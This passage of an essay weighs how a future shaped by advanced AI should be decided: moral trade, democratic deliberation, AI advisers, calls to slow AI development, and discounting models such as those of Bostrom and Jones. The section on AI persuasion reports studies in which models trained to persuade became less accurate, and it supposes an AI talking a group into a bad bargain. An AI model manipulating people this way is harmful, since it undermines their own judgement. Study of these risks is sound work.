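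Now suppose the Homebodies notice that the Expanders hate suffering. They threaten to create vast numbers of simulated minds in pain unless the Expanders hand over everything they own. Carrying out the threat would lower the Homebodies' score by 1 point and the Expanders' by 60. The Expanders compare 0 with −6 and give in, so they end up worse off than if they had never dealt with the Homebodies.

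If the Expanders had a firm reputation for never giving in, nobody would gain by threatening them. But a rival who doubted their resolve might test it. If the suffering were ten times as bad for them, at −600 points, even a 10 percent chance that somebody carried out the threat would mean an average loss of 60 points, more than the 44 they gained from the exchange. People with a conscience are also at a disadvantage, because they have more to lose from cruelty and are less willing to threaten it themselves.

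A law against threats would help, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last. The law would also have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. One test is whether a group would do the same thing if the other group didn't exist. Homebodies would pass this test if they refused to sell a galaxy, since they might want to keep it anyway, but not if they filled it with pain that they don't want.

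People gain less from trade when they want similar things. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia cares about the environment. Annie could probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, since no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. But other goods can serve two aims at once. If one group wants beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, they could work together to create beings who are both.

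The timing of the deal matters too. Most people now want things like a house and good health, and might give up their claim to distant galaxies for little in return. Once they have everything they need, they may want galaxies for themselves, or enormous monuments. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return. So a minority that wants to use distant galaxies well might do best by bargaining early, which conflicts with the advice to wait until everyone has reflected.

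Any deal also depends on what people own when they make it. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* ranks the future in AI 2040 above about 95 percent of the outcomes it considers likely, but objects to the epilogue carrying over the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI. If the Expanders had owned nothing, they would have had nothing to trade, however good their values were.

Concentrated power has a similar effect. Suppose one person in 10,000 holds the view that would make the future best. If a million people share power, about a hundred of them hold that view and can trade with others to promote it. But if a dozen people rule, the chance that any of them holds it is about 0.12 percent.

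### Asking everybody

Democracy gives people a say regardless of how much they own. It turns votes or opinions into a decision that even the losers have some reason to accept. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear from experts, talk to one another and vote. Ireland set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair in 2016, and 64 percent of the members who voted recommended making abortion available without restriction as to reasons. In a 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters agreed to repeal the constitutional ban. But the question was a familiar one, and every voter knew what the country was like with the ban in place.

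Large surveys about AI are cheaper to run but harder to interpret. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults on superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent said developers should not build it until they have shown it is safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The 64 percent also combines people who would want to build superhuman AI if researchers proved it safe with people who would still oppose it.

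The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for a report published in 2025. It found that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This difference in predictions doesn't show that the two groups want different futures. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

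In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained a model on the principles with broad support, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. The organisers left out two conflicting proposals, one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither won support across the different groups of opinion. Leaving that conflict unresolved is acceptable for a chatbot, but a society that has to divide up star systems would need to decide how to weigh individual liberty against the common good.

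AI can also help people find where they agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement for its members to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The statements dealt with British political questions, and nobody has shown that the method would work for questions such as what to do with other galaxies.

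Equal votes don't reflect how much people care. In the earlier illustration, if the Homebodies had 90 percent of the votes, they could declare every distant galaxy a nature reserve. They would lose at most 10 points, while the Expanders would lose nearly everything. Constitutional rights can protect a minority from this, but only if the people who write the constitution foresee what the minority will want.

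*Liberalism Forever* (2026) examines whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy will still hold in the far future, given advanced AI and space settlement. One of those arguments is that democracies make better-informed decisions. The mathematical version of this argument, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, seems especially vulnerable to AI. If 1,001 voters each have a 55 percent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if they all follow the same AI adviser, the majority is right only as often as the adviser.

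Future people can't vote or answer a survey, but others can try to speak for them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to imagine living in 2060 and to argue for people alive then. These residents favoured more ambitious long-term plans than those who spoke for themselves, and the town later raised its water rates to pay for better infrastructure. The exercise worked partly because people in 2060 will obviously need water. Residents would have found it much harder to speak for people with very different values, or for digital minds.

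The decision also affects who will exist to judge it. If a regime designs its citizens to support it, as MacAskill thinks one could, their approval can't show that creating them was right. So even a perfect survey of everyone who will ever live would not settle who should be created.

### Letting AI decide

Bostrom once compared the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. An AI might do it much better. Forethought expects AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human, and to let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. Someone who wants the best decision, whoever makes it, therefore has a reason to leave it to AI. Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing decisions to morally reflective AIs in the hope that they will decide better than humans.

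Some evidence suggests that people already like AI's moral advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But these ratings measure how good the advice seems, so an AI that was merely good at sounding wise would also get high ratings.

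Checking whether the advice is good is harder, because no later event will show whether a trillion barely happy lives are better than 100 billion very happy ones, the way the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right. People could ask several AIs from different companies and trust them more when they agree, but AIs trained on the same human writing may share its mistakes.

If an AI only advises, people are free to reject its advice, but doing so can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an AI gets 95 of every 100 decisions right. Ministers review them, correct two of its five mistakes, and wrongly overrule it six times. They end up with 91 good decisions, four fewer than if they had always followed the AI. If all mistakes were equally bad and easy to reverse, the ministers should give up their veto. But if one of the two mistakes they corrected would have been permanent, the veto could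 do far more good than harm.

People would also choose their AI advisers. Forethought notes that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. A voter could likewise pick an AI that never questions her religion or her party, and its advice would make her more effective but no wiser.

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected the idea of AI rule. Common Dreams quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wants a technology that gives all humans more agency, and he thinks the industry will probably have to change course to build it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of this but pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants to halt the training of new frontier models, negotiate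 an international deal with China and let society deliberate about what to do next. He thinks democratic government should set the agenda and the public should stop taking its cues from the industry.

Wang rules out a handover but doesn't say where advice ends and a handover begins. Ministers who always accept an AI's recommendations because nobody can find fault with them have handed over the decision without passing a law. *AI 2040* draws a clearer line by giving AIs control of the most dangerous weapons and leaving ordinary policy to people.

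### When AI can change people's minds

All these procedures rely on people's wishes or judgements, which AI can change. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made much less difference. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

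AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In a study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), over 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to try to change their minds. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A ban on all persuasive AI would therefore stop some of the conversations that a long reflection needs.

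Even a small persuasive effect can change a result. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a treaty on space, and an AI company talks to a third of those supporters and changes one mind in eight. Support falls to just under 50 percent, and the treaty fails. In moral trade, one group's AI could talk another group into a bad bargain without threatening anybody. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar weakness. If the order in which a simulated person hears arguments affects what she ends up wanting, whoever sets that order partly determines her wishes.

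One common proposal is to give everyone their own AI to check what other AIs tell them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that AIs would then try to persuade those AIs instead, and that nobody knows whether the defending AIs would have the advantage. The same reader asked whether a long reflection would really be a "Long Memetic War", in which the ideas that spread best win whether or not they are true.

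Organisers of a citizens' assembly could reduce the influence of AI persuasion by holding two votes. Members would hear AI advocates on both sides, vote, go home for a few months without them and then vote again. Some of the persuasion would fade before the second vote, but not all of it. When Hackenburg and his colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month, around 40 percent of the original effect remained.

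## How much the present should give up for the future

All of these procedures take time, and the long reflection might last centuries. If superintelligence could cure cancer, people would die of cancer during the deliberation. In 2026 employees and executives of the AI companies began asking for slower progress, so governments may soon have to decide how much people alive now should give up for the future.

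### What the calls to slow down ask for

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and Fortune (2026) calls their wording careful and slightly vague. A tool for slowing AI requires little sacrifice until somebody uses it, so people who disagree about whether to slow down could sign the same statement.

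In September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called this the right direction, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

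Some measures proposed since then would delay AI by less than that. In November Amodei suggested a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and he wants a delay of many years. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

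A long delay would harm sick people most. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), though nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could save, or how soon.

If AI were delayed, almost everyone would lose some income. For example, if AI raised economic growth from 2 to 4.5 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave incomes in every later year about 2.4 percent lower than without the delay. The loss would hurt most in poor countries, where people need extra money most, but workers whose jobs AI threatened would gain time to adapt. Researchers and customers would also lose some freedom. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reports. A delay would benefit everyone whom a hasty launch would have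 killed, and people who aren't born yet.

Suppose a company could switch on superintelligence tomorrow with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that waiting would lower the chance to 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare views on how long it would be worth waiting for that reduction. The answers range from a few months to more than ten million years.

### What a later benefit is worth today

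Economists usually compare a cost now with a benefit later by applying a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed. Small differences in the rate have large effects over a century. For example, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $7,600 now at a rate of 5 percent a year, but about $370,000 at 1 percent.

The usual formula for the rate goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save:

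r = δ + ηg.

- r is the discount rate.
- δ is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts each year merely because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

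The discount rate is 4 percent if δ is 1 percent, η is 1.5 and growth is 2 percent. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus both accepted this formula but came to very different conclusions about climate change. Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a rate of about 1.4 percent, while Nordhaus preferred about 5.5 percent. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

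Fast growth from AI would make it nearly pointless to save money for our descendants. If consumption grew by 10 percent a year, the same δ and η would give a discount rate of 16 percent. After 30 years, people would be 17 times richer, and an extra $1 million for them would be worth only about $12,000 to us now. A poor family that gave up income today for these descendants would be subsidising people much richer than itself.

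This argument doesn't apply to keeping future people alive and free. The formula includes ηg because an extra dollar matters less to richer people, but their lives don't matter less. Suppose growth continues at 2 percent for a century and η is 1.5. People will then be about seven times richer, and an extra dollar will be worth about a twentieth of what it is now. But they would also pay at least 20 times as many dollars to avoid the same risk of death. The two effects cancel out, so only δ is left to discount their lives. Freedom is similar, because people under a permanent dictatorship can't use their higher incomes to get free elections.

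Much therefore depends on δ. If it is 1 percent, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less just because they are later, and many philosophers agree. But if δ is zero and humanity has a long future, the formula can require each generation to save a very large part of its income for the next. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought people were entitled to refuse such demands, and accepted a positive δ partly for that reason.

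This applies to the imagined launch. If δ is 1 percent, and the number of people and their quality of life stay constant, all of humanity's future counts as much as 100 years at full weight (1 ÷ 0.01). Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth one year of everyone's life. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. At that rate, the same reduction is worth ten years of everyone's life, and with δ at zero its value has no limit.

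Someone who can't choose between two discount rates should average the present values they produce, not the rates. If 1 and 5 percent seem equally likely to be right, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $189,000 now, the same as at a single rate of 1.7 percent. Most of the average comes from the low rate, because the high one makes distant benefits almost worthless. The effective rate therefore falls the further ahead we look, and people who are unsure about discounting should give the distant future more weight than they would at the average rate of 3 percent.

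### Trading growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the wealth.

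Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an American consumes in a year. In the first year of running AI, society therefore gains 10 percent of a year's consumption and loses 6 percent (1 percent of six years' consumption), so it should start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

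How soon that happens depends on η, the same measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| η | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

When η is 1, each doubling of consumption makes life better by the same amount, however rich people already are, so they keep using the AI for 40 years despite the risk. When η is 2, even infinite wealth would improve life by only about 17 percent in this model, which isn't worth much risk of death. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the risk outweighs the gain even in the first year, and society should never switch the AI on. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore disagree about whether to use it if one thinks great wealth makes life much better and the other doesn't.

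Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk from AI if it would make them live longer. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but they can trade a lower risk of dying from disease directly for a higher risk of being killed by AI. If AI would double the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, someone who wants as many years as possible should accept up to a 50 percent chance of dying at once, even if money means nothing to her. Better medicine is therefore a much stronger reason to hurry than greater wealth.

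The model in *The A.I. Dilemma* includes no way for society to make AI safer. Jones added one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from how much people demand or pay for small changes in their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, 10,000 of them receive $10 million for each expected death. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spreading that amount over 20 years would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP each year.

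Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, in which Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His calculation doesn't need to count future generations, but it depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk. Safety spending that eliminates a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 a person, but only $10,000 if it removes a tenth of that risk.

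The $10 million figure also comes from Americans facing small risks. People can't pay more than they own to avoid a large risk, and people in poorer countries can pay much less to avoid any risk. A calculation based on what people would pay gives poor people's lives less weight just because they have less money, so it is a bad guide to a decision that affects the whole world.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

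Bostrom counts years of life instead of money, and only for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

In his simplest model, people have about 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If it goes well, it keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them an average of 1,400 more years. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if the chance p that it kills everyone satisfies

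(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

But people could also wait and make the launch safer. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year and everyone who survives a successful launch lives for a very long time. If a year of safety work would lower the risk from 20 to 18 percent, waiting raises a person's chance of reaching that long life from 80 to about 81 percent (0.99 × 0.82). If the year would only lower the risk from 5 to 4.8 percent, waiting reduces the chance from 95 to about 94 percent (0.99 × 0.952).

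For a continuous choice of dates, Bostrom's best waiting time is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk if the launch happened today, and k is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting brings no net benefit. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

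| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Every year of life counts equally** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **Later years discounted at 3%** | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| **3% discounting, and life after the launch is twice as good** | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
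| **The same, but each extra year of good life adds less** | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the model, the best wait before launching AI is longest when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If progress is rapid, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. With no safety progress and no discounting, launching immediately is the best choice in the model even at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

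The results also depend heavily on the death rate, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 percent a year. That rate gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it overstates deaths in the near future because most people die old. About 170,000 people die each day, or only about 0.8 percent of the population each year. Using 1 percent leaves some room for the population to age during the wait. With that rate, a 20 percent risk, and every year of life counting equally, the best wait is about 8.6 years instead of 8 months. This correction changes the answer more than any other assumption in that column of the table, and it makes the argument for hurrying much weaker.

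With a 1 percent yearly death rate, lowering the risk from 10 to 9 percent is worth a wait of about 13 months. That is an average, and Bostrom points out that people's interests differ. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent yearly chance of dying should accept less than three months, while a healthy 20-year-old should accept more than ten years. People who are poor or in pain also have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the wait.

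Amodei's proposal passes this test if he is right about what a delay would achieve. If two years of work halved a 10 percent risk, a person's chance of reaching the long life would rise from 90 to 93 percent. Lifland's delay of many years is harder to justify if the risk is that low, because a ten-year wait would reduce that chance about as much as a 10 percent risk does, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. But if the risk today is 50 percent, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile even if it only lowered the risk to 40 percent. So people who care only about those alive today could support either proposal, depending on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

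Critics of the paper object that people want more than years of life. Parents want their children to grow up, and many people want humanity to continue after them. If an 80-year-old dies of cancer, her grandchildren live on, but a failed launch would kill them too. Scheffler's thought experiment about the end of the world suggests that this difference matters a great deal to people alive now. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. That may offset people's concern for their children and grandchildren, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

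Critics also point out that Bostrom's simplest model leaves out futures worse than death, because it assigns positive value to every long life after the launch. A small group might, for example, control superintelligence and treat everyone else cruelly for a thousand years. Including a small chance of such a future could lower the acceptable risk considerably.

People might also live much longer without superintelligence, perhaps thanks to narrower AI tools, and Bostrom accepts that this would change the answer. If people were confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could expect fewer deaths from waiting 50 years for superintelligence than from waiting ten years today. Spending far more on medical research during a slowdown would therefore be one way to make it fairer to the sick.

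Bostrom doesn't recommend a specific policy, and he deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis. He does suggest moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before its full release, because researchers can learn more from the actual system than from weaker ones. He expects the best pause to last months or a few years. This agrees with Amodei's view that 2023 was too early to pause. However, if AI is already speeding up its own development by then, the best moment to stop may also be the hardest to recognise, and a company with a lead of only a few months couldn't wait long.

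A pause could also last too long. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water. An ordinary discount rate could explain this delay only if it were about 50 percent a minute. Officials could likewise keep postponing superintelligence because next year always seemed like a better time, especially if they were healthy enough to wait. Bostrom also lists other ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work into secret military projects, or coming so early that people wouldn't accept another pause when they needed it.

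### Counting people who don't exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who could ever live and estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses more than 100 trillion potential lives. He still put preventing extinction ahead of speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Even a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 percent of what the future could hold, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

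These two papers answer different moral questions. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, already records his point that caring only about people alive now favours developing advanced technology sooner, since it may save some of them.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues more generally that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are among those that do the most good for the far future. Even someone who accepts this shouldn't agree to wait ten million years for superintelligence, because people would face other dangers in the meantime. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics had a combined 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting 11 years would cancel the gain from lowering AI's risk from 10 to 9 percent. At 0.01 percent a year, it would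 take about 110 years. How long a strong longtermist should be willing to wait therefore depends on how dangerous a world without superintelligence is, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

People who hold a person-affecting view reject the first step of this argument because they think outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but those who would otherwise have been born wouldn't miss out on life, because they would never exist. On this view, the answer stays near 13 months.

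The person-affecting view has a strange consequence, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Delaying superintelligence by ten years would change which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century, hardly anyone alive would have been born if there had been no delay. If an immediate launch left the people of 2126 comfortable but permanently unfree, a delay wouldn't have made any of them better off, because they wouldn't have existed. As long as their lives were worth living, the launch would have harmed none of them, so the person-affecting view gives us no reason to avoid it for their sake.

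Most people find that hard to accept, and so did Parfit. He described a policy of using up natural resources that lowers the quality of life for centuries but also changes who is born, and he thought it could be wrong even though it is worse for nobody. One response is to separate how many people there are from how well they live. On this view, we have no duty to create happy people, but we do have a duty to whoever comes after us, even if our choices determine who they are. Someone who holds this view would still see extinction mainly as a disaster for people alive today, but would accept a longer delay to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

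In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing which generation they belong to. They would ask how much they could fairly expect earlier generations to save for them, and how much they would be willing to save for later ones. He thought a poor generation should save little and a richer one more, until just institutions were secure. After that, people would have to maintain those institutions but wouldn't need to make their descendants any richer.

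Rawls therefore gives us little reason to hurry towards superintelligence to make our descendants richer, and a strong reason not to risk their liberty. His view helps less with extinction, because everyone in the imagined choice is sure to belong to some generation. He also cared about how burdens are shared, so sick and poor people could fairly complain if a government delayed superintelligence and did nothing else for them. His principles suggest that a long delay should come with compensation for the people it hurts, though they don't specify how many years to wait.

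### How much anyone has to accept

A duty to the future could in principle require almost any sacrifice. If a century of poverty lowered the risk of extinction by a tiny fraction of a percent, a strict longtermist might have to recommend it. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler argued that people are allowed to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. For example, a woman who gives her own losses 100 times as much weight as other people's gains wouldn't have to give up a year of her life unless it gained others more than 100 years.

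That doesn't protect her much if the future could hold trillions of trillions of lives, because 100 is tiny by comparison. To be sure of keeping a life of her own, she would need a limit on her total sacrifice, however many people would benefit. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, but so is the amount that decent people give to charity, and few people conclude that they must give nothing or everything.

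Limits of this kind protect people from having to make sacrifices, but they don't obviously allow anyone to put others at risk. The company in the imagined launch would expose eight billion people to a 10 percent chance of death, most of them without their consent. A dying man may accept a dangerous operation for himself, but he can't accept it on behalf of his whole town. Governments already stop patients from taking many unapproved drugs, even when only the patients would bear the risk. The case for stopping a risky launch seems stronger, since the risk would fall on everyone.

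The dying man could answer that he never agreed to a delay either. That is true, and it is a good reason to keep the delay as short as safety allows and to give him the best treatment available. But it doesn't give him a veto, because every policy imposes something on people who would have refused it.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments may not need to settle how much the present should give up for the future before they act. They think longtermism is a poor basis for policy in a democracy, because it could demand extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. But the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for roads and medicines supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, even though it counts only the interests of present citizens.

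Their argument can also be used to judge how long to wait. At $10 million per life, a delay that lowers the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each American. Suppose each year of delay costs $5,000 a person in lost income. If superintelligence did nothing for health, the delay could last up to 20 years before it cost more than it was worth. If superintelligence would immediately prevent every ordinary death, each year of delay would cost another $90,000 a person in lives lost, and the limit would be just over a year. If it would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the limit would be about seven years. A government choosing a delay this way would mainly need to know how quickly superintelligence could develop cures and get them to people. It could learn more about that from what AI has done for medicine so far.

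Cost-benefit analysis and longtermism still lead to different policies in some cases. A shelter in which a few thousand people could survive a pandemic and rebuild civilisation would save only a tiny fraction of those alive today, so cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build it. A strong longtermist might pay almost anything for it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could also count what citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term survival, valued for its own sake. They expect that amount to be modest, but even a small contribution from each taxpayer could fund several shelters.
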